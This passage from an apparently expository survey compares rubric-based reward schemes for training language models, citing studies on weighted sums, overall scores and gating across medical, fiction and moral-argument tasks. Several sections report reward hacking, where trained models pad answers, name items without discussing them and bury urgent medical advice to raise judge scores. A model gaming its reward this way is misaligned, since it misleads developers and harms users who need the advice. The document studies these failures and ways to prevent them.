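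The studies below all use versions of an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose a model writes four essays about free buses and they get rewards of 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The algorithm subtracts the average, 0.50, which leaves +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. (Most versions also divide by the standard deviation.) A judge that is equally harsh on all four essays therefore doesn't change these results. But if all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

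The algorithm applies an essay's number to every word in it. If the essay that received 0.75 gives strong reasons but also insults car owners, training makes both more likely.

### A weighted sum or one overall score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways to carry out the third step. For each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, language models used a reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

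In what they call explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

This is additive aggregation. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria (applying the right formula and recommending a safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that does everything except recommend a dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that recommends the right dose but misses two of the important criteria, such as showing each step of the calculation, gets a lower reward of 3.9/5.3,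 or 0.74, even though it answers the question and the other doesn't.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but the judge's own weights stay hidden.

Both methods improved on the untrained model in medicine and science. Gunjal and colleagues found that implicit aggregation did best overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret but sometimes brittle. They report that, compared with using a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, implicit aggregation led to scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains show the value of having criteria rather than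 the advantage of implicit over explicit aggregation.

The quality of the criteria mattered more than their labels. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, models trained with implicit aggregation scored 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. In another comparison, the score was 37.2% with labels such as "essential" and "optional", 38.8% without them, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria.

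GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the HealthBench test, and HealthBench adds up the criteria an answer meets. A model that had learned to write what this judge scores highly, or to mention as many things as possible, would also have scored well. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, but they are little evidence of the quality of long answers.

### The case for scoring criteria separately

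An overall verdict doesn't show which qualities it was based on. Suppose one bus essay has better reasons, while another is better organized, better written and better at answering objections. A judge that compares them as wholes will probably choose the second, and training will then favor everything about it, including its worse reasons.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, express this argument mathematically using the Bradley-Terry model from comparative judgement. If the judge compares two answers only on their reasons, the probability that it prefers one depends on the full difference between them on that criterion. If it compares the answers overall, that difference counts only in proportion to the criterion's weight, and differences on all the other criteria also affect the result.

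They then calculate the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For two answers that are close in quality, an overall verdict reveals this much about the gap on one criterion, compared with a verdict on that criterion alone:

information from an overall verdict / information from a criterion verdict = (weight of the criterion)²

With five equally weighted criteria, an overall verdict provides about (1/5)², or 1/25, as much information about the gap in reasons as a verdict on reasons alone. It would therefore take about 25 overall verdicts to learn as much about that gap as from one verdict on reasons.

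This argument is stronger for learning about a particular criterion than for raising overall quality. Under the same model, the average of five criterion verdicts is about as informative about overall quality as the average of five independent overall verdicts, so the benefit comes from having more verdicts rather than from judging each criterion separately. However, Sunkavalli found that a language model that scores the same essay five times mostly repeats its mistakes. Asking it five different questions may be a practical way to make the verdicts more independent.

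Motwani and colleagues also combine the separate verdicts into a weighted sum, so the algorithm still gets one number per answer. To deal with this, they add one criterion every 100 steps and give it half of the total weight, while the older criteria share the other half. If reasons were the newest of four criteria, the essay with better reasons would tie with the essay that is better on the other three.

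The judge is a fixed copy of the model from before training, and it compares answers in pairs. An answer's reward on a criterion is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. The average reward in a group is always one half, so the model can't raise all its rewards together. With 8 answers and 13 criteria, each question requires 364 comparisons (28 pairs for each criterion), while implicit aggregation needs only 8 scores.

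The table compares versions of the method, all starting from Qwen3-4B. Each FictionBench figure is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's. Each HealthBench figure is the improvement over the untrained model. The consensus subset of HealthBench uses only criteria that several medical professionals have confirmed.

| Reward | FictionBench | HealthBench | HealthBench consensus subset |
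|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once, scores | 57.5% | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Whole rubric at once, pairs | 69.6% | | |
| One new criterion at a time, scores | 55.7% | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| One new criterion at a time, pairs | 73.9% | +14.60% | +25.38% |

In fiction, most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs. Introducing criteria one by one made no clear difference on its own. The gap between 69.6% and 73.9% could easily be chance, because each FictionBench evaluation uses 40 pairs of stories and so has a margin of error of around 14 points. In medicine, introducing criteria one by one produced most of the gain. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge can score medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists side effects, fairly well without a comparison.

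Three professional annotators preferred the fully trained model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. This supports the method as a whole, but the annotators did not compare the fully trained model with one trained on overall scores.

In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. The full method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps.

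### What happened when the scores were added up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against a weighted sum, separating the effect of the criteria from the effect of the rule that combines them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical questions with about 20 to 30 criteria each, then scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. One such criterion is whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

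With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that training had worked.

The answers had also become almost four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case. One criterion requires that advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the reader.

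The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the judge's verdicts became a reward. In the grouped version, the judge gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them (conjunctive aggregation). The reward is still a weighted sum across the groups. The researchers' method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, such as "fails if it presents the situation as non-urgent". The figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

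| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
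| Weighted sum, important criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and one overall score recovered nearly 40%. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped. Adjusting the weights didn't help either, even though that version also gave no credit for formatting or duplicate criteria.

None of the better rewards gives credit for a small criterion by itself. The all-or-nothing rule does not explain the improvement. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, about the same as the strict version, and the overall score has no such rule.

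These scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another. The size of the measured loss depends heavily on the judge. When scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1. A judge related to the training judge is a poor choice for checking the result because it may share the weaknesses that the model learned to exploit.

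Judges also compared pairs of anonymous answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum in 66% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. The judges were told to consider unnecessary length, which counted against the trained model.

### Why easy criteria are the rational target

Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is found by multiplying each criterion's share of the weight by the probability of meeting it, then adding the results. Raising that probability by one percentage point adds an amount that depends only on the criterion's weight, not on how hard the criterion is or what else the answer contains. Reminding a patient to drink water can therefore earn as much as recognizing an emergency, though it is much easier for a model to learn.

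Grouping changes this. Suppose for simplicity that meeting one criterion doesn't affect the chance of meeting another. If pᵢ is the probability of meeting criterion i, the value of raising it is:

∂(expected reward)/∂pᵢ = (the group's share of the total weight) × (product of the probabilities of meeting the group's other criteria)

For example, three of the criteria for the bus essay each have 10% of the total weight. The model organizes its essays well 90% of the time, writes clearly 90% of the time, and answers the objection 20% of the time.

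| Criterion | Probability of meeting it | Value under a weighted sum | Value in a group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizes the essay well | .90 | .10 | .30 × .90 × .20 = .054 |
| Writes clearly | .90 | .10 | .30 × .90 × .20 = .054 |
| Answers the objection | .20 | .10 | .30 × .90 × .90 = .243 |

The sum rewards improvement on all three criteria equally, so the model will improve whichever is easiest. In a group, answering the objection is worth 4.5 times as much as either of the other two.

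The same formula shows the weakness of large groups. If a group has four criteria and the model meets each 20% of the time, it meets all four only about once in 600 answers. In nearly every batch of eight, all the answers would fail the group, so the algorithm would have no differences to learn from. Similarly, when the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of batches. Appropriateness was as good as with several groups, but coverage was lower (33.5 against 35.0).

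### Testing a reward before training

A developer can look for this problem without training anything. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
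| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Rewording changes the reward by about a point, so smaller changes mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item adds 7.3 points, while dropping the key advice subtracts only 0.9. If the two effects are additive, an answer that does both scores more than six points higher than one that does neither.

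The grouped criteria fixed the first problem but not the second, since dropping the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. This is probably because many of the groups containing that advice had already failed on another criterion and so already earned no credit. ProRubric did somewhat better, with a drop of 2.2 points, but that still seems a small penalty for omitting the answer's most important point.

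Another edit, which added correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for, raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points, far more than naming an item did. Rubrics that mostly list things to include will reward almost any additional content, so this effect is also worth testing for.

Early checks during training are also useful. In a second set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps under the weighted sum, but only to 50.3 under ProRubric. A developer who scored a few hundred answers at step 50 on criteria kept out of training could stop the run before wasting the other 250 steps.

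### Evidence on the other side

A weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse. The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, and scored them all on four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The right-hand column shows how much naming an item raised the weighted-sum reward.

| Domain | Untrained model's appropriateness | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Effect of naming an item |
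|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

In writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points under the sum, and both rubric-free judges strongly preferred the trained model. The results in medicine were the opposite, which the edit tests would not have predicted, since adding unrequested material raised the reward almost as much in writing (18.9 points) as in medicine. The researchers do not settle why the results differed. Perhaps the untrained model's writing was so thin that adding to it usually improved it, whereas a worried parent needs a short answer. ProRubric still did better than the sum in writing, and so did one overall score, which produced a gain of about 27 points in the only run that tested it.

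Despite the damage in medicine, training raised the smaller model's average across seven benchmarks covering all four domains, by 6.4 points with a weighted sum and by 7.7 with ProRubric. The weighted sum did slightly better than ProRubric on ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many points.

None of the alternative rewards in the table of medical results brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1 either. ProRubric came close, at 53.6, with a strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model, but then the model hardly learned anything and coverage was only 28.4. ProRubric is still a weighted sum across its groups, and the model can still gain by writing more.

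A simpler method did better on both medical measures. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate a published collection of answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Rubric scores seem safer for choosing among finished answers than as a reward for a model to maximize, since answers written before the scoring can't be tailored to it. Performance fell in other areas, including a 12-point drop in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond for the larger of the two models.

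The gains that Motwani and colleagues report on the consensus subset are harder to reconcile with these results, because they too added up criterion scores. But their 13 criteria are broad qualities, such as recognizing how urgent a problem is, which an answer can't satisfy by naming one more item. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 8,192 in the other study. And they trained on conversations from the consensus subset, with criteria drawn partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so their test was less independent of the training. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger comes from adding up many small, easily met criteria, and that adding up a few demanding ones may be much safer.

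### Whether incomplete rubrics are to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues reported earlier in 2026. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the untrained model. The gains were mostly on criteria about completeness or whether something was present. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed rubrics that leave out important ways an answer can fail. If no criterion penalizes burying the urgent advice, the reward does not discourage it.

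The later experiments let us compare the two explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Completing the rubric raised appropriateness under the weighted sum by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did (8.9). Doing both helped more than either alone, so both explanations seem partly right.

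The comparison slightly favors the added criterion, which requires nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria but had far more weight than an ordinary item. In a rubric that ProRubric would divide into four groups, it would get a fifth of the total weight, compared with a few percent for a typical criterion. The training judge also applied it badly. In a sample of cases where the untrained model's answer had failed this criterion, about half of the failures were unwarranted, according to a review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

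### Other ways to repair the sum

Some criteria deserve credit only if the answer meets another one first. An essay can't answer the cost objection convincingly without discussing cost. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model draw a graph of such prerequisites for each rubric before training. If a criterion has one prerequisite, its score becomes:

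adjusted score = score × (prerequisite's score + (1 − prerequisite's score) × λ)

Here λ is the share of the credit that remains if the answer doesn't meet the prerequisite at all. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. For example, a penalty for missing caveats may apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

Suppose a confident tone leads the judge to give the bus essay 0.9 for a convincing reply, but only 0.1 for discussing the cost. If the prerequisite is strong, the 0.9 becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

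On 500 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with these adjusted scores reached 62.9, compared with 56.7 for a plain weighted sum. Graphs with randomly placed links gave 55.8, so the placement of the links matters. Strict gating, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, gave 54.6. In human-labeled cases, strict gating kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while the softer rule kept 65%. Under strict gating, a judge's mistake about one criterion can remove the credit for several others, so it is risky when the judge is unreliable.

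Lv and colleagues also tried writing each prerequisite into the text of the criterion and then using a plain sum. This raised the average score across three benchmarks and two models from 66.5 to 70.2, while the graph raised it to 73.3. Better wording alone therefore gave more than half of the graph's benefit. The graph can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks, and the benchmarks also score answers with rubrics, so the study doesn't fully test for the kind of damage found in medicine. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, though, people who expressed a preference chose the graph-trained model 73% of the time.

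Developers can also make only the essential criteria strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Under this rule, the answer about sodium bicarbonate that never recommended a dose would get 0 instead of 0.81.

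With three sets of training data, the method beat training on the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. That comparison changed several things at once, including whether a rubric was used at all, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed. A program can check the answers to most of the criteria in the reward-model data, which makes a strict gate safer than it would be for criteria that require judgment.

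The last repair addresses a different fault in the sum. Equal weights don't guarantee that criteria have equal influence, as is also the case with human raters. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges whose scores reflect how confident they are that an answer meets each criterion. A judge may give 15 for yes and −15 for no on one criterion, but only 2 and −2 on two others because it is less confident about them. An answer that meets only the first criterion then scores 30 points more than one that meets none, while an answer that meets only the other two scores just 8 more, despite meeting more criteria.

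Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap between yes and no, but this made the rankings worse. The share of groups that one judge, Mistral-7B, ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. One cause is that widening a small gap also magnifies the random error in the judge's scores.

Fan and colleagues propose limiting extreme scores instead, with lower and upper limits based on the typical low and high scores in each group of answers. With limits of −3 and 3, the emphatic criterion would be worth 6 points and the two hesitant ones still 8 together, which puts the answers in the right order. They report that this method ranked answers better than the others they compared, and that using it as a reward gave the best score on a writing benchmark.

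However, they consider a ranking correct when the answer that meets more criteria comes first. The medical experiments show that this standard can fail badly when one criterion matters more than the rest. Limiting extreme scores makes the sum a more accurate count of the criteria met, so it is useful only if the developer wants a count.

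## Choosing a reward for philosophical writing

Developers have little direct evidence about which reward to use when training a model to write philosophy. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a comparison between rewarding the components of a philosophical argument separately and rewarding an overall score. The most similar experiment used only an overall judgment.

### A model that judged its own moral arguments

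In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether rewarding good arguments would improve a model's moral judgment. They took 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model wrote each dilemma's competing duties as logical formulas, and a logic solver confirmed that in 156 of the dilemmas a person could fulfill either duty but not both. The model in training then had to argue each dilemma from five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics.

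That model was a small version of Google's Gemma 4, which the researchers call 4B. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, then judged them itself by comparing all 28 pairs in both orders. If the verdict depended on which answer came first, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers turned the results into a strength score for each answer, much as in comparative judgement, and subtracted a penalty for being longer than the rest of the group.

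The judge had to reason through Wachsmuth and colleagues' 15 criteria and then say which answer was better in logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall verdict affected the reward, so the method is close to implicit aggregation. The table shows how the model did on separate tests before and after training.

| Test result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
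| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever side is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave firmer but no better verdicts, and it questioned the user's premises less often. It scored its own answers for framing and indirectness. The measured rate of accepting the user's framing was much higher when a larger Gemma model did the scoring, at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

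The model also wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and its answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compares each answer only with the others in its group of eight, so it can't stop all eight from getting longer together.

The next table shows how closely the verdict on each aspect of argument agreed with the overall verdict. For human-written arguments, it gives the share of pairs in which the verdict on that aspect matched a clear overall verdict. For the model's own answers, it gives rank correlations.

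| Judge and arguments | Logic | Rhetoric | Dialectic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, human-written arguments | 82.4% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| 31B, human-written arguments | 98.6% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
| 4B, its own answers | .68 | .53 | .94 |

On human-written arguments, the small judge's overall verdict matched rhetoric most often, and the large judge's matched logic most often. But on the answers the small judge rewarded during training, its verdict followed dialectic most closely and rhetoric least. A developer who tested the small judge only on human-written arguments could have wrongly expected training to reward mainly rhetoric. Developers therefore need to test a judge on the trained model's own writing as well as on human essays.

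The aspects also differ less than the percentages suggest. Almost all the mismatches were ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the arguments, and an aspect favored the opposite argument in at most 1.2% of pairs. On these human-written arguments, rewarding the three aspects separately would have given much the same result as rewarding the overall verdict, perhaps because of a halo effect.

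No version of the experiment rewarded the criteria separately, so the results don't compare holistic with analytic rewards. The researchers trained only the 4B model, once for each version, and nobody checked whether people found its arguments better. They also found that putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt cut order-dependent verdicts to 2.1%, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. Consistency seems fairly easy to produce, and it is poor evidence of good judgment.

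### Training runs that reward parts of an argument

Several other projects reward more than one aspect of reasoning, but for different purposes. *MoralReason* (2025) uses a multi-part reward to teach models to decide moral cases by a chosen framework. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, uses a judge to score moral reasoning on four dimensions, and warns that such a reward may select for moral language rather than moral behavior. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) combines several reward signals, including one that discourages stock replies, to train a model to answer academic reviewers.

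In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a second model scores each one. The reward depends only on whether the combined scores lead to the correct verdict on the claim. This avoids rewarding arguments that merely look good, but it requires claims whose truth is already known.

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, come closest to testing separate components, although their subject is scientific argument. They trained small Llama models on tasks such as classifying evidence and writing rebuttals to reviewers. The reward was a weighted sum of four components: a correct answer, reasoning consistent with that answer, reasoning traceable to the source, and the right format. A further factor lowered the reward if the reasoning was too short or had too little in common with the source.

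They then retrained the smallest model, leaving out one component each time. Without the reward for correct answers, its accuracy at telling supporting from refuting evidence fell from 68.75% to 7.5%. Without the reward for consistent reasoning, its F1 score for detecting evidence, which gives more weight to rare cases than accuracy does, fell from 43.2 to 33.3. It would get the same score by answering "irrelevant" every time. Its accuracy on this test rose from 71.0% to 99.5%, but nearly all the sentences were irrelevant.

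Removing components one at a time would be a good experiment for philosophy too. But the correct answer mattered most here, and philosophical essays have no equivalent. The evidence test also shows how easily a bad outcome measure can make a damaged model look better.

### Criteria that a judge can score alone

A judge can score a criterion on its own if applying it doesn't require first deciding whether the rest of the argument works. Two examples are whether an essay states a thesis and whether it names an objection. The judge can also score whether the essay describes its opponents fairly if it has a text by those opponents for comparison. Without one, the judge may accept a familiar caricature.

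These criteria are also mostly easy to meet, so they should carry little weight. They need careful wording too, because a criterion can easily reward an essay for mentioning something rather than doing it. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested whether AI agents had correctly diagnosed a hidden effect in an experiment. A keyword search caught 90% of the real diagnoses, but 36% of the conclusions it flagged didn't contain one. The researchers replaced the search with two language-model judges and counted a diagnosis only if both agreed.

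A program can check whether an inference is valid if the argument is in formal notation. *ArgGYM* (2026) trained a model on structured arguments, using a program to check its answers, and the model's success rate on held-out problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. For an essay, though, someone must first translate the prose into notation, and a generous translator can make a bad argument valid by adding a missing premise. The solver in the moral dilemma experiment could confirm that two duties conflicted as written, but its formulas couldn't express that one outweighed the other, which is often what a moral argument is about.

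### Criteria that depend on others

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts, which *GroundWork* (2026) uses to let people and language models examine the same argument. Grounds are the evidence for a claim, a warrant is the reason that evidence is relevant, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier limits the claim, and a rebuttal is an exception where it may not hold. In the paper's example about protected bike lanes, the rebuttal is that a city shouldn't build them where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access.

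A judge that scores grounds, warrant and backing separately could give full marks to excellent evidence for a claim other than the essay's thesis. The score for grounds should therefore depend on whether the warrant connects them to the thesis, and backing should score zero if there is no warrant for it to support.

A reply to an objection should earn reward only if the essay states the objection and the objection matters. If the reward ignores importance, a model can learn to raise trivial objections and refute them. One solution is to multiply a score for the objection's importance by a score for the reply's success, just as a rated critique's centrality can be multiplied by its strength. If an objection would refute half of the essay's case and the reply removes 80% of its force, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A perfect reply to an objection that threatens only 5% of the case scores 0.05.

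This formula would give no reward to an essay whose thesis faces no serious objection, so the developer should choose questions whose answers do face serious objections. The developer should also prefer questions that need a detailed answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) suggests using positions that take more explanation to criticize, because raters are then less likely to read a sophisticated argument into a vague text.

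### When to use a gate

Consider an invented example with five yes/no criteria, each worth 0.2.

| Criterion | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| States a thesis | Yes | Yes |
| Describes its opponents fairly | Yes | Yes |
| Names an objection | Yes | No |
| Answers the objection | No | No |
| Has a valid central inference | No | Yes |

If the reward is the sum of the criterion scores, both essays get 0.6. But essay B is only incomplete, while essay A doesn't support its thesis at all and also gives the reader a reason to doubt it. If the reward is gated on the central inference, so that an essay gets 0 when that inference fails, A gets 0 and B still gets 0.6.

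Now suppose that the judge is wrong about the inference 20% of the time and right about everything else. Under the sum, a mistake can only help A, raising its score to 0.8, and can only hurt B, lowering its score to 0.4. The expected rewards are:

- Essay A: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.64
- Essay B: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.56

The sum therefore favors the worse essay on average. Under the gate, A gets 0.8 when the judge wrongly passes its inference and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.16. B gets 0.6 when the judge correctly passes its inference and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.48. The table adds a third rule, which combines naming and answering an objection into one criterion, leaving four criteria worth 0.25 each.

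| Rule | A, perfect judge | B, perfect judge | A, 20% errors | B, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Objection and answer combined | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gate on the inference | 0 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Combining the two dependent criteria ranks the essays correctly even without a gate. The gate widens the gap between them, and would still favor B on average if it were wrong 40% of the time.

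The gate's disadvantage appears with a third essay that meets all five criteria. One time in five, the judge wrongly fails its inference, and the essay gets 0. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the essay loses to B in 16% of comparisons (0.2 × 0.8). Under the sum, it never loses to B, because its lowest possible score is 0.8 and B's highest is 0.6. A gate is therefore good at keeping bad arguments from earning points, but it sometimes gives excellent ones a 0.

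Each added gate makes such mistakes more likely. If the judge wrongly failed a perfect essay at each of three gates 20% of the time, the essay would pass all three only 51% of the time. This fits Lv and colleagues' finding that strict gates did worse than a plain sum, while a softer discount did better.

A softer gate for the invented essays might multiply the sum by 0.2 instead of 0 when the inference fails. With a perfect judge, A would then get 0.12. The main benefit is that essays with failed inferences can still get different scores, which gives the model something to learn from. If the model writes a valid inference only one time in ten, a strict gate with a perfect judge gives all eight essays in a group 0 about 43% of the time. *ArgGYM* reports a more extreme case, in which one type of problem earned a reward in just 1 of 2,480 sampled answers and the model still couldn't solve any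 problems of that type when training ended.

The best gates depend on something the developer can check independently. In mathematics, *PAPO* (2026) found that a reward based only on a judge's rubric scores climbed to the maximum of 1.0 as the model learned to exploit it. When the rubric score counted only if the final answer was correct, the reward stayed moderate. For philosophy, a program can check that quotations appear in the source, and a person can verify the key inference in some set exercises. A gate on whether a premise is true would be much riskier, because philosophers disagree about many premises and the judge might enforce its own views.

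### What to record without rewarding

Length is useful to track but risky to reward, and the moral argument experiment suggests the same is true of the frequency of words like "must" and the share of verdicts that stay the same after reordering. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to read the essays, but rewarding them directly would teach the model to produce them whether or not the argument improved.

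A definition that survives more counterexamples is not always better. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models proposed definitions of concepts, looked for counterexamples and repaired the definitions, a method philosophers have used since Plato. After many rounds, the definitions became longer and less natural, and they started going in circles. Suppose a model defines a promise as a statement that one will do something. Some predictions also fit this definition, so the model adds a clause about intention, then others about threats, jokes and promises made under duress. Each repair may be correct, but the final definition can explain less about promises than a simpler one with a known exception. A developer could count the counterexamples a definition survives and use an overall judgment to decide whether the repairs were worth making.

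The same applies to long rubrics. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asks models to write at least 20 criteria for judging responses to a moral dilemma, with weights from −3 to 3. The criteria must be neutral between moral theories and reflect what most good answers would include, rather than one line of argument. That neutrality is worth copying, but using the total of 20 small criteria as a reward would encourage the padding that appeared in the medical experiments. It is safer to use most of them only for diagnosis.

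*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, already works this way. Its official result comes from blind overall comparisons between pairs of proposals. It also collects scores on separate dimensions, but only as diagnostics, because adding them up would give equal weight to very different qualities. The moral argument experiment shows the value of such records, since the researchers could not have discovered that their reward followed dialectic without the saved verdicts on all three aspects.

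### Where the overall judgment belongs

The overall judgment should probably provide most of the reward. The judge can consider a short list of criteria first, then give one score or choose between two essays, and a gate or discount can lower the result if an essay fails an essential check. A judge working this way can credit an original idea that no criterion covers and notice when two good replies contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some support for this approach from medicine, where one overall score did less damage than a sum of the same criteria.

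The moral argument experiment is a reason for caution, since training on an overall judgment made the model decisive without making it more accurate. Having the model judge itself may have been part of the problem. The judge left 33.5% of human-written pairs undecided before training and 47.3% afterward, although on the pairs that both versions decided, its choices agreed with people's about as often as before. The 31B model left only 10.7% undecided. A fixed, stronger judge would at least avoid a reward that changes as the model learns. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues never trained with one, so it is unclear whether this would have prevented the shift in style.

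Asking the judge to reason for longer may not help much either. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested several models with and without extended reasoning on their rated critiques. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's ordering error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both differences could be due to chance, and newer models may make better use of the extra reasoning.

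### Checking the reward

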